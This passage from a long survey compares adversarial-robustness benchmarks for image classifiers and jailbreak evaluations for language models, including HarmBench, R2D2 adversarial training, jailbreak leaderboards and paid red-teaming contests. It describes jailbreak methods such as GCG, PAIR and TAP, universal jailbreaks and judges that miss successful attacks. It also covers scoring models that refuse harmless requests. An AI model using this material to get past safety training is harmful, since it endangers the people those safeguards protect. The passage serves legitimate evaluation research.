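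Another kind of defence, designed to reject suspicious images instead of classifying them, can look worse than it is because the benchmark counts only wrong labels. C14, a defence of this kind, ranks last under all four norms, with a DOI of 1.3 under ℓ∞. Croce and Hein note that it isn't robust without the option to reject.

The benchmark also leaves out displaced pixels, colour shifts and everything else that an ℓp norm describes badly. Robustness to several norms only partly carries over to other attacks. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10s on eight attacks that none of the networks had trained on, including stickers, snow and Elastic. The E-AT network classified only 15.9% of the images correctly under all eight, though this was better than the 8.6% for the best network trained on one norm and 2.0% for the ℓ∞-trained one.

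Scionis and colleagues say that others could add black-box attacks, patches and semantic changes to the pool, because the method needs only a distance for each image. Anyone doing so would first have to broaden the definition of a query, which currently counts passes through the model. Patches and colour shifts would also need their own measures of size, since a distance in one attack type has no direct equivalent in another.

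## Evaluations that let new attacks in: an open image contest and HarmBench

Every benchmark described so far publishes its list of attacks, so anyone who builds a model later can prepare for them. RobustBench accepts new attacks on its entries, but they must stay within the table's ℓp limit. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image, as long as people agreed on what it showed. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) made a more modest change for language models. Its attacks are public but varied, and developers may not tune a model on the harmful requests in the test.

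### Any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle

The Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge is a contest with one task, telling birds from bicycles. People find this easy, and ordinary networks can do it perfectly on normal photographs.

In an ℓp test, an attacked image keeps the original's label because the change is small. Without a limit on the change, people have to label every submission. At least three people look at each image, and the image counts only if all of them are certain that it contains one of the two objects and not the other. The object must also be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture.

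Under these rules, attackers can take new photographs, render 3D scenes, combine pictures or generate them with another model (Brown and Olsson, 2018, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*). They can't submit pictures of a bird riding a bicycle or a bird half hidden by a branch. The organisers wanted to make the task as easy as possible for defenders, so even a winning defence would have shown robustness only on clear pictures of two objects.

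Brown and colleagues illustrate how little an ℓp test covers by calculating that fewer than one in 10⁴⁴⁹⁴ possible images lies within an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 from any image in an ImageNet test set. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all possible images are random static that nobody would call a bird or a bicycle. Their better argument is that attackers have other methods, such as rotating a picture or trying many ordinary photographs until one fools the model.

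### The right to abstain

A defender's model can answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and it loses only if it names the wrong object. To stop defenders from abstaining on everything, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. The model may abstain on the rest of that set and on every image an attacker submits.

Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that can ask for confirmation when it is uncertain whether its owner has asked it to send someone a private message. Adversarial Frontiers does not let models abstain, so the contest would have been a fairer test of the defence in the Adversarial Frontiers pool that rejects suspicious images. However, an attacker who can make a model abstain whenever they like can make it useless, and the contest does not count this as a failure.

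### Why one confident mistake counts as defeat

A defence loses the contest if its model mislabels even one unambiguous image, however many others it gets right. A model that mislabels 1 of 1,000 attacked images and one that mislabels 300 would both lose, although their average scores are 99.9% and 70%.

This is because an attacker who has found one such image can reuse it repeatedly. An average over a fixed list of attacks measures how often those attacks succeed on typical images, which is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who needs only one success. Union accuracy is a better guide, but it still averages over the test images, whereas in the contest the attacker chooses the image as well as the attack.

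The result therefore depends on how hard people try, and a defence might survive because few people attacked it. Each team may submit up to ten attacks a day, or 900 in the 90 days that a defence has to survive. If each attack had an independent 0.1% chance of success, a defence would survive one team that submitted all 900 attacks about 41% of the time, and ten such teams about 0.01% of the time.

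The rule also hides how much robust accuracy has risen, because every model in RobustBench's ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10 would count as broken under it.

### The prize rules

Brown and colleagues tried to ensure that people would attack the defences. Each new defence must come with its source code and trained model, and it must withstand every image that attackers have already submitted. Every few weeks, a review board "stakes" the most promising defences by offering a small prize for breaking each one. Half of the total prize money goes to the first staked defence to remain unbroken for 90 days, and the other half goes to attackers.

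A team can also fund the prize for breaking its own defence. It gets the money back if nobody succeeds, so this option should appeal mainly to teams that are confident in their defence.

The organisers publish all submitted attacks at the end of each week. Later defenders can train on these images, as they can on the attacks in a fixed benchmark, but they still have to face images that nobody has made yet. The contest's attacks are therefore unforeseen in a stricter sense than StAdv is for an ℓ∞-trained model.

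### A warm-up without a sequel

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted defences to beat three fixed attacks. SPSA searches for ℓ∞ noise by estimating gradients from the model's scores. The boundary attack searches for small ℓ2 changes using only the model's decisions. The third attack tries a grid of rotations and shifts. The contest's code page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results as percentage accuracies, with each model allowed to abstain on a fifth of the images.

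| Defence | Submitted | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary ResNet, trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| adversarial training by Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Brown and colleagues had warned that a perfect score here might mean little, and built a defence to show this. It adds random noise to the image and reports only 0 or 1 for each class. The noise keeps moving the decision boundary that the boundary attack tries to follow, and the rounding leaves SPSA with no gradient to estimate. This stops both attacks without making the network more robust. The defence offers no particular protection against rotations and shifts, because that attack tries them all.

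The code page still lists the December 2019 entry as under review and the full contest as in preparation. The last change to the code came in September 2020, according to the project's Good First Issue listing, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*. The full contest seems never to have opened, so the 90-day rule remains untested. A later competition took up only the attackers' side of the idea. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), contestants could make large, visible changes to an image as long as people still saw the same thing in it.

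### HarmBench's requests and attacks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests. Mazeika and colleagues found that, before HarmBench, research teams had tested jailbreaks with at least nine different set-ups, and few papers compared the same methods.

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, which Mazeika and colleagues call behaviours. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 include an image. The topics include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Developers may tune an attack or a defence on 100 of the requests, but not on the other 410 or anything equivalent to them.

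This split keeps HarmBench's test requests out of training, so it protects against a different kind of overfitting from ImageNet-UA's rule, which excludes the test attacks. A developer may train against any of HarmBench's attack methods and still qualify. Both benchmarks rely on developers to follow these rules honestly.

The evaluation has three steps:

1. An attack method turns each request into one or more prompts.
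2. The model answers each prompt, always choosing the likeliest next word piece, up to 512 pieces.
3. A judge decides whether each answer carries out the request.

The score is the attack success rate, the share of prompts that succeed, so a lower score is better for the model. Because the steps are separate and the code is public, a researcher can add an attack by writing only the first step, or add a model by having it answer the prompts.

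HarmBench's first comparison covered 33 language models and 18 attack methods. Some methods search for effective text using the model's gradients, some have a second language model write the prompts, and one reuses human-written jailbreaks. The baseline is an undisguised request. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack.

Among models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger ones were no more robust than smaller ones of the same family. Robustness differed much more between families, so Mazeika and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, similarly credits later progress to developers' effort and investment rather than to smarter models.

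### How the judge decides

Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model, a version of Llama 2, to judge the answers to most requests. For requests for copyrighted text, a program checks whether the answer contains the protected words.

An attack counts as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker asked, even if it did so badly, so malicious code that doesn't run still counts. Otherwise, a model could look safe just because it is incompetent.

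Earlier studies often judged whether an attack had succeeded by searching the model's answer for stock refusal phrases. With that method, changing answer length alone could move the success rate by up to 30%. Mazeika and colleagues therefore fixed the length and tested candidate judges on difficult cases, such as answers that start with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs, and answers to a different harmful request. Many earlier judges failed these tests.

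### Training against one family of jailbreaks

Mazeika and colleagues also used HarmBench to test their own defence, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 is a form of adversarial training that uses GCG, a gradient-based attack, in the way that adversarial training for images uses PGD.

GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters, which is far too slow to repeat at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 prompts and improves eight of them a little at each of its 500 steps. Producing eight prompts from scratch at every step, or 4,000 in total, would take about 1,300 hours on one GPU. The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU-hours.

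The training minimises the sum of three losses. Two of them concern the attacked prompt x:

L_away = −log(1 − f(t | x))

L_toward = −log f(r | x)

Here f gives the probability that the model produces a certain text after x, t is the reply the attack aims for, and r is a fixed refusal. The first loss is about 2.3 if the model gives t a probability of 90%, and about 0.1 if the probability is 10%. The third loss comes from ordinary conversations and keeps the model useful.

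GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Llama 2, the next most robust models. But over a larger set of attacks, R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate, behind the same two Llama models. Like the models specialized for ℓ∞ attacks in Adversarial Frontiers, it ranks first against the attack it was trained on but lower when the test includes more attacks.

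The R2D2 model did better against every attack than Zephyr, which was built from the same base without R2D2. The gains were smaller for attacks unlike GCG, especially PAIR and TAP, in which a second language model revises the prompt after reading the target's replies. Some protection still carried over to these attacks, more than StAdv training gave against ℓ∞ noise. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several different attacks. The R2D2 model scored slightly lower than a comparable model on a test of general conversation (6.0 versus 6.5).

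All these figures are from early 2024 and describe models that are now long out of date.

### What does not carry over from images

Image benchmarks can run an attack at ε = 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and plot how accuracy falls. Jailbreaks have no such scale, and the length of the edit is a poor measure of strength because changing one word may matter more than adding a page. ImageNet-UA's six strengths and Adversarial Frontiers' curves therefore can't be used for jailbreaks, at least in their present form. The available substitutes measure the attacker's effort or the damage. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

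HarmBench also has no counterpart to the reference models behind MultiRobustBench's competitiveness ratio. Training a large language model against each family of jailbreaks would be expensive. Another obstacle is that a chatbot can get a perfect score, an attack success rate of zero against every jailbreak, by refusing everything, so the best achievable score is meaningless unless the benchmark also measures usefulness. Image classifiers don't have this problem because they have to name the right object, and even one trained against a single attack makes mistakes.

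Finally, the judge may miss a harmful answer or mark a harmless one as harmful, so a language-model score can be wrong in either direction, whereas measured robust accuracy on images can only be too high.

### Known techniques in new combinations

HarmBench soon became part of broader evaluations such as *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which tested 24 models on five safety benchmarks. But *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, calls existing evaluation practices inadequate.

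The industry consortium MLCommons released a draft jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes its main measure, the resilience gap, which is the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share when the same requests come with publicly known jailbreaks. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of 39 systems received a lower grade under attack, and six of those dropped two grades on the five-grade scale. No system was graded above "Good".

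These results do not rank named models, because MLCommons kept the systems anonymous. The gap alone would also be a bad ranking score. A system whose safe answers fall from 95% to 85% has a gap of 10 points, while one whose safe answers fall from 60% to 55% has a gap of only 5, though it is less safe both before and after the attack.

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, names the models it tests. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The requests cover five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

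The leaderboard's measure of robustness is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Price is a sensible replacement for ε because it measures what an attacker must spend, but it depends on the attacker's skill. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, so an expert would need far fewer tries. The random and expert methods still agreed closely on which models and subjects were weakest.

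Even with perfect judging, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still work.

Timm and colleagues also compared their three automated judges with human labels on 600 answers. The judges agreed with the human labels on 89% of the answers, but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. If those rates held for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of the requests to pass the 75% threshold. The leaderboard therefore probably undercounts universal jailbreaks, though this should affect weak models too.

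More importantly, Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running them at this scale would cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. PAIR and TAP, two of the attacks that R2D2 handled least well, adapt in this way. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore describes the results as a minimum standard and says that the team held some attacks back.

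### Counting unnecessary refusals

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, launched a safety ranking of 56 models on 1 December 2026. Its index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests with the rate at which it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, to keep a model from winning by refusing everything. The index gives more weight to the refusal rate.

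This serves the same purpose as the 80% rule in the bird-or-bicycle contest, but that rule is an entry requirement, and answering more ordinary pictures earns nothing extra. In a weighted average, a model can make up for some unnecessary refusals by being stricter with harmful requests.

Only one of the index's five evaluations tests refusals under adversarial techniques, so a high rank is weak evidence that a model resists many families of jailbreak. *Proprietary Problems* (2026), from the security company Cisco, recommends that developers publish success rates for each attack family with every model release, which would show weaknesses hidden by a combined score.

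### Attacks from open contests

The security company Gray Swan runs the closest current equivalent to Brown and colleagues' contest. It pays people to jailbreak models and uses what they find to build private tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's ranking site opened on 1 December 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ranks 54 models by the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

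| Model (November 2026) | Chemical (%) | Biological (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 |

Gray Swan keeps the test items secret so that they stay out of training data. This prevents developers from preparing for the exact prompts, as they can with HarmBench, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. Contestants attack anonymous models, whereas Brown and colleagues' bird-or-bicycle contest would have given them the defender's code.

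The contests attract a lot of effort. Gray Swan relaunched them in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In one that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, while the rest averaged 133 breaks each, so the average across all participants understates what a skilled attacker can do.

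The rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An average score rightly shows this wide gap, but all 24 ranked models would lose by the standard of the bird-or-bicycle contest. Even at 0.3% per attempt, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

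## Do these leaderboards reward general defences?

A general defence holds up against attacks its makers did not prepare for. People who rank defences across multiple attacks hope that only a general defence can reach the top. The benchmarks differ in most of the choices that affect whether this hope is realistic.

| Benchmark | Attacks and strengths | Yardstick | Ranking score | Training on the test attacks | Who may add attacks | Upkeep |
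|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | one norm at one strength per table | none | lowest known robust accuracy | expected | anyone, within the norm's limit | newest ℓ∞ entry from 2024 |
| ImageNet-UA (2023) | eight types, mainly at one strength | none | average accuracy | banned | fixed list | code, but no public table |
| CARBEN | six changes combined | none | accuracy under the combination | allowed | fixed list | public table since 2022 |
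| MultiRobustBench | nine types at 20 strengths | small networks trained on each attack | average or lowest ratio | allowed and disclosed | anyone | same nine types in December 2025 |
| OODRobustBench | six types at one strength | line fitted to other models | average accuracy | allowed | fixed list | final paper in 2024 |
| Adversarial Frontiers | four norms at all strengths | best result in the pool for each image | area under the curve, per norm | allowed | anyone, by extending the code | released July 2026 |
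| Bird-or-bicycle contest | any clear picture | human labels | one mistake loses | past attacks public | anyone | never opened |
| HarmBench | 18 methods, no strength scale | none | average attack success rate | allowed, but test requests banned | anyone, by extending the code | part of wider tests since 2024 |

RobustBench has the narrowest tests and by far the most entries from researchers outside its own team. The only contest that would have accepted any kind of attack never opened.

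A leaderboard encourages general defences only under certain conditions. Useless models must score badly. Developers must not be able to climb far just by preparing for the listed attacks, or by improving against a few attacks that resemble each other. Enough people must also compete that the ranking influences what they build.

### A model that always gives the same answer

A program that answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image is right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst-case score on MultiRobustBench is at least 10.

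The exact score should depend on the reference networks' accuracy on unmodified images, where they do best. Dai and colleagues do not report that figure, but undefended networks reached 94.8% in Laidlaw and colleagues' work and 95.2% in Hsiung and colleagues'. If the reference accuracy is 95%, the program scores 10/0.95, or about 10.5, which is more than three times the 3.30 of the best entry in 2023.

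The program would also have the best possible stability constant, zero, because its accuracy never changes. It would do much worse in the average table, where matching the leader's 67.76 would require reference networks that get only about 15% of the images right under a typical attack.

The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues has a similar weakness. No change to a picture of a cat makes the program mislabel it, so the distance for every cat is infinite and the defence frontier never falls to zero. The index measures areas up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, so it would be undefined for every model in the pool. Capping ℓ∞ distances at 1, the full range of a pixel value, would fix this, but it would give the program an average distance of 0.1, or 25.5/255. That is probably higher than any real model's average, so the program would lead the ℓ∞ ranking.

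MultiRobustBench's entry rules exclude a strictly constant program because its gradients are zero, but they allow one that is nearly constant. For example, adding 1,000 to the "cat" score of an ordinary network leaves all the gradients of its scores nonzero but makes it classify every input as "cat". Readers would notice either model immediately because the table lists clean accuracy, which would be 10% for both. A minimum clean accuracy, like the 80% rule in the bird-or-bicycle contest, would exclude them.

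The program therefore doesn't undermine the leaderboard, but it is a useful baseline that newer models still fall short of. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests ten CIFAR-10 models under 12 attacks. Each model was trained on either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ noise alone, some with an additional penalty. Their clean accuracies range from 78% to 91%, but the highest union accuracy is 8.4%, below the 10% that the "cat" program would get.

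### Training on the listed attacks

When a leaderboard publishes its list of attacks, anyone can train a defence on them. None of MultiRobustBench's 16 original entries had been trained on all nine attack types, though CAS was later trained on most of them.

An experiment in the 2025 paper shows how much a defender can gain this way. The researchers started with a WideResNet-28-10 trained on ℓ2 noise and fine-tuned it each time they introduced another attack. At each stage, for each image, they trained on the known attack that gave the largest loss. The figures are union accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent.

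| Trained on | Under the training attacks | Under all four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7 | 1.2 |
| ℓ2, StAdv | 51.3 | 12.4 |
| ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞, ReColor | 36.0 | 36.0 |

A leaderboard that included only ℓ2 and StAdv attacks would give the second model 51.3%, although ℓ∞ noise defeats it on seven out of eight images. That score would mostly reflect the model's preparation for those two attacks.

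The third model is more encouraging because it never trained on ReColor, yet adding ReColor to the test lowers its union accuracy by only 0.4 points. Training on a list of attacks can therefore produce some generality if the attacks are different enough. However, ReColor is an easy addition. The model keeps 65.7% accuracy under ReColor alone, and ℓ∞ noise or StAdv probably already caused errors on most of the images that ReColor breaks.

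A longer list of attacks would not necessarily make this strategy too slow. Training a new network on the worst of the four attacks took 61 hours, but training it on one randomly chosen attack per batch took 13 hours and still reached a union accuracy of 30.8%. With random selection, each batch needs only one attack, however long the list is.

### Disclosure, bans and secret attacks

MultiRobustBench has a "% attacks seen" column that shows what percentage of the test attacks a defence was trained on, but this figure does not affect the ranks. A defender who cares mainly about rank therefore still has a strong incentive to train on the benchmark's attacks.

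The column counts only attacks used in training, but Dai and colleagues' formal definition of a defender's knowledge set also includes any attack that helped to select the model. A team could train 20 models on ℓ2 noise, test them all on StAdv and submit the best one. The column would still show 2.76%, the same as for a team that had never tried StAdv.

Picking the best of several versions can also raise a defence's rank by chance. At an accuracy of 3.3% on 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.18 percentage points. If 20 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 0.33 points above the average. The gap between first and second place in the worst-case table was 0.26 points. Versions tested on the same public images share some of their errors, so the real advantage would be smaller, but it could still decide such a close ranking.

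One remedy would be to rank models only on attacks they were not trained on. MultiRobustBench already plots two scores, CR-in and CR-out, which appear to separate attacks inside and outside the training set. But ranking by CR-out would test each model on a different set of attacks. A model trained on Elastic and StAdv, the two hardest types, would be tested only on easier ones and might score well as a result.

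ImageNet-UA bans training on its test attacks, so every qualifying model faces the same unseen attacks. This makes it the better way to find out whether a training method generalises. It is less suitable for choosing a model to use, because a sensible developer would train on every attack that seems likely. Even if every team obeys the ban, the field can adapt to the eight test attacks over several years, because researchers see which methods did well on them and build on those methods.

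Talluri lists the reliability of fixed attack sets as one of five contradictions in the research literature, because new attacks can reverse a ranking. Secret attacks would address this by preventing training or tuning on the test, but secrecy makes the results hard to check. The corrections to MeanSparse on RobustBench were possible because later testers could study the defence and the standard attacks. If a secret attack worked badly against a defence, the defence would look robust and outsiders could not find out why.

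Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because each published score reveals something about the hidden attacks, and a team that submits many versions can learn which changes help. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and accepts that outsiders can't check its results. A compromise would be to hide the attacks for one round, then publish them with the results so that outsiders can repeat the tests, and use new attacks in the next round.

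Rewarding general defences depends on a steady supply of new attacks. RobustBench accepts better attacks, but those only search more thoroughly within the same norm limit. Inventing a new kind of attack is harder, and although MultiRobustBench invites contributions, its list of attacks has not grown since 2023.

### How the choice of attacks sets the weights

Dai and colleagues weight all 181 test conditions equally, so kinds of attack with more conditions count for more. In 2023, the leading model was 2.32 points ahead of the second-placed model. The last column shows how much the second-placed model would have had to raise its ratios on each kind of attack alone to draw level.

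| Kind of attack | Conditions | Weight (%) | Gain needed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pixel and JPEG noise | 100 | 55.2 | 4.2 |
| displaced pixels | 40 | 22.1 | 10.5 |
| ReColor | 20 | 11.0 | 21.0 |
| LPIPS | 20 | 11.0 | 21.0 |

A team that wants to climb the average table should therefore work on noise. Better protection against noise is useful, but it doesn't necessarily make a model more general. In Dai and colleagues' own experiments with LPIPS training, synthetic images improved the worst ratios for noise but made the StAdv and ReColor attacks more damaging.

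The formula's average can weight attacks by any distribution, such as how often real attackers choose each one, but reliable figures for that would be hard to get. Equal weights are a reasonable default, as long as readers remember that this weighting depends on how the list divides attacks into types.

Two models from the 12-attack test in the 2025 paper show how easily the division can change a ranking. One was trained on ℓ2 noise with a penalty on how far an attack can move its class scores, and the other had ordinary ℓ∞ training. The last three rows are calculated from the published accuracies, all in percent.

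| Score | ℓ2 with penalty | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| union accuracy | 5.9 | 1.3 |
| average over 12 attacks | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| average with ℓ∞ counted twice | 47.8 | 48.8 |
| average without Kaleidoscope | 50.7 | 49.5 |

Counting ℓ∞ noise twice puts the ℓ∞-trained model ahead, although neither model has changed. A benchmark can unintentionally double-count noise by including two similar noise attacks, or one attack at two strengths.

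When anyone can contribute attacks, the weights are easier to influence. A tenth attack type at 20 strengths would reduce the weight of each existing type on MultiRobustBench from 11.0% to 10.0%. A team could probably raise its defence's rank by contributing several attacks that the defence handles well. Maintainers could prevent this by grouping the attacks and weighting the groups equally, but they would have to decide which attacks belong together. LPIPS attacks, for instance, can change both colours and fine texture, so they could reasonably go into more than one group.

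Averages can also hide large differences in security. The 2025 paper compares three ways of training a network from scratch on ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor.

| Training on four attacks | Average accuracy (%) | Union accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| largest loss | 54.2 | 37.4 |
| average loss | 54.5 | 30.4 |
| one random attack per batch | 54.3 | 30.8 |

The averages differ by only 0.3 points, and the most secure model has the lowest average. The seven-point difference in union accuracy would matter against an attacker who can choose among the four attacks.

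A worst-case score avoids the problem of duplicates, because adding a copy of an attack can't change the minimum. But a single attack can determine the whole score. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues report that spatial attacks mostly determine the worst-case results, so the worst-case table is close to a ranking by resistance to displaced pixels. It would reflect other weaknesses only once a model handled displacement well enough for another attack to become the worst.

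### Cost and the number of entries

A broad test takes a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues ran 2,880 evaluations for the original 16 models and also trained the reference networks. The most capable image models are missing because they would take too much computation to test, so the table's results may not apply to them.

The table also had only about 17 entries in 2025, while RobustBench's ℓ∞ table for CIFAR-10 has 98. A small ranking puts little pressure on researchers, because they lose nothing by leaving a model out and beating 16 others is only a modest achievement.

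MultiRobustBench has not become the standard way to report results, and even researchers who worked on it do not always use its scores. The 2025 paper shares three authors with it, including the first author, but gives as its main results average and union accuracy over four attacks at one strength each, with no competitiveness ratios. This is a sensible choice for a study that compares many training runs.

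Maintenance can slow down on popular sites too. At the end of August 2025, the last change to RobustBench's code was five months old.

AutoAttack stops working on an image once the attack succeeds, so the most robust models, which matter most to the ranking, take the longest to test. In the ℓ∞ tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack used 183 queries per image on one of the weakest models and 6,691 on one of the strongest.

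Scionis and colleagues also found that fewer queries can be enough to rank models. They ranked the models using 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the order was identical at all three query counts, and the other two had only ties or small swaps at 4,000. A maintainer could therefore cut the number of queries by two-thirds with little effect on the ranks.

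Storing results can reduce the computation needed to add attacks to a leaderboard. Once the maintainers have saved each attack's results on the reference models, they only need to run the new attack. This reduction applies to the four norms in Adversarial Frontiers, and it is not yet known whether it would be as large for displacement or colour changes.

### What a broad table makes visible

Despite these weaknesses, a broad table is much better than a single-attack table at exposing narrow tuning. In the 2025 paper, the researchers took a network already trained on ℓ2, StAdv and ℓ∞ in turn and fine-tuned it on ReColor alone. These are its accuracies before and after this fine-tuning, in percent.

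| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| unmodified images | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| ReColor | 63.5 | 69.0 |
| ℓ2 | 70.5 | 66.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 41.6 | 29.6 |
| StAdv | 11.2 | 3.9 |
| average over the four attacks | 46.7 | 42.3 |
| union of the four attacks | 7.7 | 2.5 |

A ReColor leaderboard would show a clear improvement in both robust and clean accuracy, but either multi-attack score shows that the model got worse overall. The plain average is crude, but it is enough to discourage this kind of tuning.

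Broad tests also reveal failures that narrower tests miss. OODRobustBench found that accuracy against the training attack hardly predicts an ℓ∞-trained model's accuracy under StAdv, so the only way to find that weakness is to test against StAdv directly. Similarly, a single table would not show the reversals between norms that Adversarial Frontiers reports.

For someone building a defence, the detailed results can be more useful than the rank, and they are valuable even if few teams compete for first place. MultiRobustBench has a plot that compares a model's accuracy under each attack with that of networks trained directly on that attack. If a model gets 5% under StAdv where the reference networks get 50%, its builder knows that much better protection is possible. If the model's accuracy is low but matches the reference, the attack is probably very hard to defend against.

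### Ranking defences by how quickly they adapt

Another approach is to accept that new attacks will succeed at first and to reward defenders who recover quickly. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) criticises defences that train once and then stay fixed, and proposes continual adaptation instead. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* tests a method designed to meet a precise standard for this, which some of the same researchers had proposed in an earlier position paper. The standard has three parts:

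- a grace period after the discovery of each new attack;
- a loose limit on the model's loss during the grace period;
- a stricter limit at all other times.

For each image, the loss uses the worst of the attacks known so far, so the defender can't neglect old attacks while learning a new one.

Continual robust training starts with adversarial training on one attack, then fine-tunes the model whenever a new attack appears. The initial training lasts 100 passes through the data and each update lasts ten. One version chooses the attack for each batch using the rule from E-AT, which picks attacks more often when the model does badly against them.

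The researchers add a penalty to both stages:

R = average over images x of [ max over permitted x′ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ]

Here h(x) is the list of class scores for image x, and x′ is an attacked copy. The penalty is large when an attack can move the scores far. A theorem in the paper explains why this penalty should help. Apart from a sampling error, a model's losses under two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of the average distances that the two attacks can move the scores. The losses must therefore be similar if neither attack can move the scores far.

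The theorem does not guarantee protection against a new attack, because the sum includes the distance for that attack, and the initial training reduces only the distance for the known one. The experiments are better evidence of such protection. When the model was trained only on ℓ2 attacks, adding the penalty raised accuracy under StAdv from 2.1% to 48.2% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.2% to 89.4%.

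The next table compares two CIFAR-10 models, one with the penalty and one without, as new attacks are added. Union accuracy covers the attacks known at each stage.

| Newest attack | Union without penalty (%) | Union with penalty (%) | Hours without | Hours with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 (initial training) | 69.7 | 69.8 | 8.7 | 17.2 |
| StAdv | 48.1 | 55.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 29.0 | 35.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
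| ReColor | 29.4 | 34.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 |

The penalty doubles the initial training time, but each later update is still much faster than retraining. Even the fastest way of training from scratch on all four attacks took 13 hours and reached only 30.8%.

The penalty has a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on the largest loss. That method reached 36.0% without a penalty, and its total training time was almost the same (26.8 hours compared with 26.9). But its last update took 8.5 hours instead of 3.4, and the model had almost no protection against StAdv before its first update. The penalty therefore helps most by speeding up recovery and protecting the model beforehand.

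The standard can be demanding. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the error rate may be at most 70% during a five-hour grace period and 50% afterwards. When StAdv arrives, the model with the penalty has an error rate between 52% and 69% on the two known attacks, and a 3.5-hour update lowers it to 44%, so the model meets both limits. When ℓ∞ noise arrives, the error rate is at least 85%, and it is still 64% after the update, so the model fails both.

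Part of the second failure comes from the first update, which helped the model resist StAdv but lowered its accuracy under ℓ∞ noise from 34.0% to 15.4% before the defender knew about the ℓ∞ attack. Quick adaptation can therefore make a model less general, at least for a while.

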